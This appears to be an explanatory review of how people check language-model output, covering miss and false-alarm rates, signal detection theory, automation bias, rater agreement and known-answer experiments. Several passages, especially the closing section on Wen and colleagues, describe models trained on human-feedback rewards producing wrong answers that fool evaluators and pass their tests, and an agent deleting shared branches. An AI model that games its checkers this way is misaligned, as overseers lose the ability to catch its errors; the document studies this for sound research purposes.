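# How well people check the output of instruction-tuned language models: error rates and what user studies can show

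## What checking a model's output involves and how checkers' errors are counted

An instruction-tuned language model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow requests. The first stage of training teaches the model to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. The further training uses example answers and, usually, ratings from people who compare or grade what the model writes. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do agents, which are programs in which the model also takes actions, such as running commands or sending email. A checker is anyone who judges whether such a model's output is good enough to accept, including paid raters, professionals and ordinary users.

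People need to check a model's output because a wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking a hard exam. Training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible false statements instead of answering "I don't know". Human ratings can add to the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until the second model gives its outputs high scores. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the second model inherits that preference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024)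 describes the outcome as a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people.

Errors are becoming rarer, but some remain for checkers to find. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rate of hallucinations (confident false statements) in OpenAI's tests fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with the model Astra.

### Four checking jobs

Raters judge outputs so that developers can train a model or measure it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a request and pick the better of two models' answers. In other projects, raters mark single answers as correct or incorrect. Raters seldom need the answer for their own use. An error they miss counts as a success in the training data or the benchmark score, and a model trained on such ratings may produce more errors of the same kind. Preferring one answer to another is also a weaker judgment than accepting it, since the better of two answers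 can still be wrong.

Professionals check drafts before approving them, as when a doctor reads a letter to a patient or an engineer reads a pull request (a set of proposed code changes). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes teams at Adobe and Nuro whose coding agents work unattended and give engineers finished pull requests to review. These checkers can correct the output as well as reject it, so the catch rate depends on what the researcher counts. If a doctor corrects two of the three errors in a letter, the catch rate is two thirds when the researcher counts corrected errors and zero when the researcher counts fully corrected letters.

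People who check a model's answer for their own use often asked because they did not know the answer. They have to find a second source or redo the calculation. They decide how much effort the question is worth, and usually nobody records their conclusion.

Approving an agent's next step is the newest of these jobs. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. A wrong output here is an action that the user did not authorise or that does damage, even if it is technically flawless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches"; the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Whether that was wrong depends on what the user meant. Users also make these decisions in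 the middle of other work, dozens or hundreds of times a day by Anthropic's account.

To score any of these checkers, a researcher needs a reference answer, the verdict taken as correct. For a computer program, a set of automatic tests can provide it. For a question about a long text, Wen and colleagues used the joint judgement of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. If the reference answer is wrong, a checker's correct rejection is counted as a false alarm. Researchers sometimes leave out doubtful cases. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested an automatic error detector against human consensus and excluded every output on which the annotators disagreed. This makes the reference answers more reliable, but it probably removes the hardest outputs from the count.

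### Misses, catches and false alarms

An output is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results. For example, a checker might read 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and accept 40% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 40 misses | 60 catches | 100 |
| Output is right | 855 | 45 false alarms | 900 |
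| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

A miss is a wrong output that the checker accepts. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted, here 40%, and the catch rate is the remaining 60%. A false alarm is a correct output that the checker rejects or marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs rejected or marked this way, here 5%. Error prevalence is the share of all outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, here 10%.

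The same 40 misses yield different percentages depending on what one divides by. They are 40% of the wrong outputs, 4% of all outputs and 4.5% of the 895 that the checker accepted. Whoever uses the accepted outputs cares about the 4.5%. With p for prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, that figure is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

A study that reports only the share of accepted outputs that contain errors measures the model and the checker together, because that share falls when the model improves even if the checker stays the same. The miss rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that the checker accepts, is a better measure of the checker.

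Many papers write "false positive" instead of "miss" or "false alarm", and they mean opposite things by it. Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong output that a person judged correct, which is a miss. Anthropic, writing about an automatic filter on its agent's actions, uses "false-positive rate" for the share of harmless actions that the filter blocks, which is a false-alarm rate. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* uses the term the same way. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, use "false positive" for the machine's own mistake of diagnosing disease in a healthy tissue sample. The confusion arises because "positive" can mean "this is correct" or "there is a problem here". A reader who mixes up the conventions will take a rise in undetected errors for a rise in needless interruptions. "Miss" and "false alarm" avoid this because each term makes clear which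 kind of mistake it refers to.

The checker in the example gives the right verdict on 915 of 1,000 outputs, an accuracy of 91.5%. That looks respectable until one works out the score of a person who approves everything without reading it, which is 90%. Several quite different checkers can be set beside the original one on the same 1,000 outputs:

| Checker | Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Approval rate | Accuracy | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
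|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker in the example | 60 | 45 | 89.5% | 91.5% | 4.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Rejects only 15 blatant errors | 15 | 0 | 98.5% | 91.5% | 8.6% |
| Rejects 105 outputs at random | 10.5 on average | 94.5 on average | 89.5% | 81.6% | 10.0% |

The person who stops only the 15 blatant errors has the same accuracy as the checker who catches 60. On accuracy, a checker beats blanket approval only when catches outnumber false alarms, as 60 outnumber 45 here. Let prevalence fall to 4.2%, with the miss and false-alarm rates unchanged, and the checker catches about 25 errors while rejecting about 48 right outputs. Accuracy rises to 93.5%, yet blanket approval would now score 95.8%. By this yardstick the checker has become worse than useless, although nothing about the checking has changed. (Whether rare errors also make people less watchful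 is a separate question.)

An approval rate is even weaker evidence. The random rejecter approves 89.5% of outputs, the same as the checker in the example, but does not lower the share of errors among the outputs it approves. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people approve single actions by reflex. That may well be right, but the rates would also differ if most actions were harmless and many plans were poor. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing which actions and plans were wrong, and an approval log does not show that.

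### Sensitivity and criterion

Even a catch rate can mislead, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore insist on recording false alarms along with misses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how observers pick out a faint signal from noise, as a framework for people who oversee AI. The theory uses both rates to separate sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence for one.

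The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the checker. Correct outputs arouse a little, through an odd phrase or an unfamiliar fact. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, and both curves have the same width. The checker sets a threshold and rejects any output whose suspicion level is above it. The catch rate H is the share of wrong outputs above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs above it.

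Two formulas recover the hidden quantities from these rates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give them in their standard form:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A checker whose d' is zero cannot tell correct output from incorrect output. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Because the response being counted is rejection, a positive c means that the checker leans towards accepting output, and a negative c means that the checker leans towards rejecting it.

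For the checker in the example, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645. So d' is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and c is −(0.253 − 1.645)/2, or about 0.70. This person can tell right from wrong outputs fairly well and tends to accept an output when unsure.

Suppose the same person becomes more suspicious, without learning anything or reading more carefully, until the false-alarm rate reaches 20%. Sensitivity stays at 1.90, so the catch rate rises to about 85%. The checker now lets through 15 wrong outputs instead of 40, and only 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. But the checker also rejects 180 right outputs instead of 45, which is more than five additional false alarms for every additional catch. Accuracy drops to 80.5%, far below the score for approving everything. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. It may be worthwhile for prescriptions, but hardly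 for routine emails. To catch 85 errors while still rejecting only 45 right outputs, the checker would need a sensitivity of about 2.7, which requires better knowledge, better evidence or more time.

Gan and Gan show the same effect with a much weaker checker. In their mathematical model of an organisation whose staff have lost practice, people detect 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Allowing 20% false alarms raises detection to 50.6% with no gain in skill. These values are calculated, but they indicate that greater suspicion alone can more than double the share of errors caught. Experiments on new training or warnings for checkers therefore have to report both rates. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of language models' decisions, offers a rule of thumb for interpreting them. A rise in both catches and false alarms suggests a shift in response bias,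 while fewer catches with more false alarms suggest a loss of sensitivity.

Sometimes d' and c both change. Anthropic reports that the quick first stage of its automatic filter let through 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the blocked harmless actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The full filter is much worse judged by misses alone, but it distinguishes dangerous from harmless actions better, with d' rising from about 2.9 to 3.6. It also leans much further towards letting actions pass, with c rising from roughly zero to 0.85. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the exact values are uncertain.

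Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on right outputs and accuracy on wrong ones. A checker who approves everything scores 50%, however few of the outputs are wrong. The score does not show the checker's criterion, which is how readily they judge an output to be wrong. Dong and colleagues tested whether language models could tell when a request needed a software tool, and two of the models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it for most requests, including many that did not need it.

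A study using this method needs right outputs as well as wrong ones, and often more right ones than wrong ones. Gan and Gan calculate that, for a checker who catches half the errors at 5% false alarms, 100 wrong and 100 right cases give an estimate of d' with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.25. With 400 right cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. The extra right cases help so much because false alarms are rare at this setting, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of how often a rare event happens. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, d' can't be computed without a correction for a participant who raises no false alarms. And if the two curves differ in width, d' and c no longer separate cleanly, and researchers have to use a more elaborate version of the index.

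### Automation bias

People checking a machine's work may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept output because a machine produced it, with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and healthcare, long before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define it as "the tendency to use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Gan and Gan note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed to allow effective human oversight, including awareness of automation bias.

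Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a pharmacist passes on the incorrect dose in a drafted answer. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an engineer asks a model to review code, fixes the three faults it lists and does not look for a fourth. If the reference answer marks an incomplete output as wrong, both errors count as misses.

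Showing automation bias requires a comparison with people who work without the machine, since a checker may miss an error for lack of knowledge. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such a comparison. Correct alerts from the prescribing software reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts at all. They also acted on false alerts. Vicente and Matute had volunteers do an easy task, sorting images of invented tissue samples by predominant colour, with suggestions from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. Even after a warning that AI can err, the assisted group made more mistakes than people who sorted alone. Inability cannot explain that result, because people did the task well without help.

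*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Vicente and Matute found that participants who were told the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its incorrect suggestions less often than participants who were told it was right 80% of the time. This is compatible with the review's conclusion, because the warning reduced the bias without removing it. The warning may also have made participants more suspicious of all suggestions, which can be tested only by measuring the share of correct suggestions they rejected.

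In terms of signal detection theory, automation bias can raise a checker's criterion for rejecting an output or lower their sensitivity to errors. A checker who reads the output properly but trusts the machine too much has too high a criterion, and encouraging suspicion will help. If the checker has lost sensitivity because they no longer look at the evidence, encouraging suspicion will mostly make them reject outputs at random.

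A machine's silence or reassurance may mislead people more easily than a false warning, because a warning tells them where to look. In the prescribing experiment, omission errors outnumbered commission errors overall, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found a similar asymmetry when language models did the checking. Fabricated assurances that code contained the necessary safety check lowered the detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points, but fabricated alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

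## Rating studies: agreement, accuracy and majority votes

In a rating study, people judge a set of outputs and researchers count the verdicts. Most of these studies aim to measure the model rather than the raters. To assess the raters, researchers usually compare them with one another, because they have no reference answer. Much of what rating studies report about checkers is therefore how often they agree, not how often they are right.

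### How raters record their verdicts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes several rating formats that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request, and each ranking yields six to 36 pairwise preferences. The contractors also graded single answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as whether the answer contained a made-up fact.

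Researchers have since used pairwise preference to evaluate professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked people from 44 occupations to compare work products such as reports, slides and spreadsheets without telling them which came from a model and which from a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise preference with scoring. A model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers either compared two answers or scored each one against a rubric (a checklist with points). The lawyers preferred the answer of intended higher quality in 66.9% of comparisons. Rubric scores put the intended better answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring took more than twice as long. However, the intended order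 is an imperfect reference answer. A second language model, asked to choose between the top two levels, picked the top one only 69 times out of 100.

Rating scales and panels of raters differ a great deal even within one field. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 studies of model-written replies to patients. In one, two doctors judged whether replies were appropriate and complete. In another, seven dermatologists and three non-physicians rated readability, empathy and accuracy, among other qualities. An average of such ratings describes the drafts, but with only two raters it also reflects how those two people tend to rate.

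Of these formats, only error marking lets a researcher count misses and false alarms, and only if there is a reference answer. A researcher cannot tell from a score of 4 out of 5 whether the rater noticed a wrong dose in the model's output.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and, when nearly all outputs are fine, close to useless. Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers and each flags six as wrong, but they have only one flagged answer in common:

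| | Rater B accepts | Rater B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater A flags | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. But two people who each flagged six answers at random would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. By chance, both raters would accept 0.94 × 0.94 of the answers and both would flag 0.06 × 0.06, so p_e is 0.887. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Between them, the raters flagged eleven answers, one of which was flagged by both.

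If each rater had flagged half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports similar figures for human and model coding of how people worked. The two codings agreed 90% of the time on two phases of the work, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.81.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

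D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts fell on the items at random. For the two raters above, alpha is 0.12. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with ordered scales, where a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 1 and 5. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual thresholds as above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong ones.

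*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a real case similar to the invented one. Experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers and reached consensus on 92.26% of the questions, yet alpha was 0.34. The paper attributes the low alpha to the small number of raters, which gave a single differing answer a large effect. The standard for consensus was lenient, because only two of the three experts had to agree, which always happens on a question with two options.

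When errors are rare, a few verdicts can change kappa and alpha a lot. If the two raters in the table had both flagged the same three answers instead of just one, kappa would have been 0.47. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when most verdicts are the same. For the table above it is 0.89, so readers can't interpret "good agreement" without knowing which index the researchers used.

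### How often raters agree

The contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A separate group, hired without the screening test the first group had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

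Later studies with other raters found similar rates of agreement. *HREF* (2024) collected four preferences per pair from online workers with university degrees, and a worker matched the others' verdict 67.0% of the time. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, but they usually saw different versions of the answers, so they were agreeing about quality levels rather than identical texts.

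Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement between professionals grading work products. Their measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other has a preference. They considered kappa and alpha less applicable because their graders' scores were ordered (win, tie, loss). That is a fair objection to plain kappa but a weak one to alpha, which has a version for ordered scores.

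Agreement also depends on how different the two outputs are, so these percentages don't show that lawyers are worse raters than contractors. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work graders could more easily tell from a professional's.

Written standards help in some tasks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that two experts who classified sources by editorial rules reached an alpha of 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for a second standard. But in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts who rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of joint practice. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), the highest alpha among evaluators of language-teaching tasks was 0.10.

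Research proposals are about as hard to judge. To test whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten such researchers for *TASTE*. Four of them scored each of 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the colleagues in the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, but this covered only about 60 comparisons.

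The study's headline figure of 77% comes from a further selection. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. For each proposal, they then drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The same proposal came out ahead in 77% of the 85 pairs they could check this way. A more usual comparison, with a single researcher who had scored both proposals, gave 83%, but Baig and colleagues note that it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% therefore estimates how well experts agree on cases chosen for being clear, and the 53% is a better guide for proposals picked without that filter.

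Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers differed. In 17% of disagreements one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. These are ordinary checking errors that a conversation can correct. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In such cases there may be no reference answer against which to judge their ratings.

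### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Raters who respond to the same surface feature will agree with each other, and their agreement will look like reliability. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by varying tone. They instructed models to answer in a cautious, assertive or ordinary style and hid the instruction from the raters. Online workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves.

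| Style of answer | Workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Highest catch rate these figures allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Workers marked errors in 4.3% of answers, but 20.3% contained errors, so even if every mark was correct, workers caught at most about a fifth of the errors. For assertive answers, they caught at most 9% and missed at least 91%. These percentages are rough, because the samples are small and the calculation assumes that the researchers' own verdicts are correct. Still, it is clear that assertive answers contained the most errors of the three styles and that workers reported the fewest in them. Yet in an earlier part of the same study, workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1,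 which Hosking and colleagues call good.

Workers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. These answers had little relevance to the request shown, but their facts were as accurate as before. Workers still marked more factual errors in them.

In recent studies, length also swayed raters or at least correlated with their choices. Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer answers up to the point where repetition set in. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker legal answers to reverse which answer in a pair was longer. From 300 such comparisons, they estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in picking the intended better answer. They caution that this need not be bias, since good legal work often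 covers more special cases and so takes more words. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of ratings in several languages, found the strongest human preference for longer responses in Hindi, where raters chose the longer one as more relevant in 85.6% of cases. The direct evidence on assertiveness is older and comes from 2023 models. Current models write differently, so the size of the effect may have changed.

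### Majority votes and rare errors

Many projects have several raters judge each output, such as a committee of three for a safety task, and adopt the majority verdict. This works well against random slips but badly against errors that most raters miss, and these shared misses may become more common as wrong outputs become rarer.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In this prevalence effect, a person searching for something rare answers "nothing there" more readily, so misses rise and false alarms fall. Signal detection theory describes this as a shift in the person's criterion for reporting a find. Researchers have observed the effect in radiology and baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined how it affects majority votes. Their items were photographs of white blood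 cells, so their error rates can't be used as estimates for people checking a model's answers.

Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted the photographs into blasts (described to them as cancerous) and other cells. The students knew the proportion of blasts in each block and received no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them. The researchers then drew seven individual verdicts at random for each photograph and took the majority, which missed even more. When 25% or 50% of the cells were blasts, majorities missed fewer than individuals did. When 90% were blasts, majorities raised more false alarms than individuals did.

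The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the probability that one rater judges an item correctly, and let three raters judge it independently. The majority is correct if all three are, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Subtracting p shows what the vote has gained:

3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

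The factors p and 1 − p are positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on 2p − 1. Voting helps when p is above one half and hurts when p is below it. More voters strengthen the effect in both directions:

| One rater catches the error | Majority of three catches it | Majority of seven catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 48.9% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
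| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |

The third row corresponds to the students' miss rate of 51.1%, where the predicted loss is small because p is only just below one half. The last row matters more for text. A group of raters may catch 60% of errors on average and still contain few who would spot a particular subtle one. The majority then outvotes those few, so voting discards correct verdicts on the errors that are hardest to find. Voting with three raters also cuts a false-alarm rate of 5% to 0.7%, so a project that measures only overall accuracy will show an improvement despite this loss.

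The formula also assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, such as trusting an assertive tone, additional votes add less information. If they all make the same errors, seven raters are no more accurate than one.

Epping and colleagues tried to make majority votes more accurate in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others, but 20% of the unlabelled images for everyone. Half of the groups answered yes or no to whether a cell was a blast, and the other half gave the probability that it was.

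When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of other cells. Balanced feedback lowered the misses and raised the false alarms, making the two error rates much more even, as a shift in criterion would. This suggests that the examples people practise on affect how readily they report a problem, even when the real work stays the same.

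Probability answers helped once the researchers combined them. In the condition with 20% blasts, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts, and groups who gave probabilities missed far fewer. This is because averaging probabilities preserves the difference between someone who thinks a blast is 45% likely and someone who is certain there is none, while yes-or-no answers count both as "no".

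The largest gain came from correcting the probabilities afterwards with a function that stretches and shifts them:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

In this formula, p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β so that the corrected values fitted the images with known answers. This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's α. Applying the correction to each person separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%. Applying it again to the average of nine people brought misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

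The averages before this last step show why it worked. About three quarters of the cells that the group gave a 29% to 43% probability of being blasts were blasts. The group had noticed something in these images, but its answers were below 50% and so counted as "no" until the correction moved many of them above it. Among the image classifiers trained with 20% blasts in the feedback, those trained on the corrected labels also missed the fewest blasts.

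Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, and the participants had chosen to enter the contests. The method also depends on items with known answers. To use it for language models, a developer would need a set of outputs that have reliable reference answers and contain the kinds of error raters meet in practice.

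## Experiments with known answers: how often hired evaluators accept wrong output

In a known-answer experiment, researchers collect outputs that have reliable reference answers, hire people to accept or reject each one, and count the misses and false alarms.

The miss rate in these experiments depends on conditions the researchers set. A time limit keeps the task close to paid rating work, but people with more time might catch more errors. A bonus for correct verdicts discourages careless clicking and may make evaluators more careful than raters on a flat fee. Researchers often dismiss careless people after a practice round, so the result describes only those who passed. They also tend to make about half of the outputs wrong, so that there are enough errors to measure the miss rate. Wrong outputs are usually rarer in everyday use, where people would probably miss a larger share of them because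 rare errors are easier to overlook (the prevalence effect).

### Natural and planted errors

Some experiments use natural errors, which the model made, and others use planted errors, which researchers inserted. Natural errors are what checkers face in practice, but somebody has to find them before an experiment can use them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study of model-written code at OpenAI, used both kinds. Its natural errors came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low because of a clear problem. Since one person had already caught these errors, the set leaves out many of the hardest ones and probably inflates the catch rate.

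The same study hints at how much raters overlook. It re-examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless. A second rater working alone substantially marked down 6% of these answers. When the second rater could read a model's criticism of the answer, the figure was 24%. The gap does not measure how much the criticism helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem.

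To plant errors, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. McAleese and colleagues also asked them to confirm that a model trained to criticise code missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The planted bugs were therefore harder to find and more severe, on average, than the natural ones, so a catch rate based on them may be lower than the rate for everyday errors.

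Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the altered code. They could run it and look things up, and they took about 50 minutes per item, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame short reviews, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge (of particular software libraries, for example) and the difficulty of the bugs.

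Planting errors also lets researchers prepare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so a difference in verdicts cannot come from the topic. With natural errors, the questions a model gets wrong are often ones that people also find hard.

Researchers can avoid relying on errors that an earlier rater caught by choosing tasks whose answers a computer or a slow, careful reader can verify. This lets them study errors the model made naturally, however hard they are to spot, but only on tasks such as programming puzzles and questions about a fixed text.

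### Reading and programming under a time limit

Wen and colleagues took this approach to test whether training on human-feedback rewards makes a model's errors harder to spot. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most people would need more than ten minutes to read that much, so evaluators had to search the text for evidence. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own test cases. The reference answer came from automatic tests, an average of 34 per problem.

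The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a practice round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. They hired 20 people for the programming task, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. Some of the people they dropped had submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On programs, evaluators who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

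Evaluators stated how confident they were that the output was correct, in steps of 25 points. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Counting some of the unsure verdicts as acceptances would have raised the miss rates.

Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators judged outputs from before and after the reward training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

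| Task and source of the reward | Incorrect verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. On the reading questions, random guessing would give a wrong verdict half the time, so the 58.5% in the first row is worse than chance.

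Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates from about 100 questions per set-up that the model got wrong both before and after training. If each output received one verdict, each miss rate is uncertain by nine or ten percentage points in either direction. The increases are too large for this uncertainty to explain. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for 90% of the programmers, although the statistical evidence for the programmers is weak because there were only ten of them (p = 0.049).

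The evaluators became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, rather than just more lenient towards better-written output. Incorrect verdicts on programs rose by 14.4 percentage points and approvals by 14.3. An additional miss adds one error and one approval, while an additional false alarm adds one error and removes one approval. Since the programs' correctness hardly changed, nearly all the additional errors were misses, and false alarms stayed about the same. Greater leniency alone would have reduced false alarms.

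The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. One passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator tried. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

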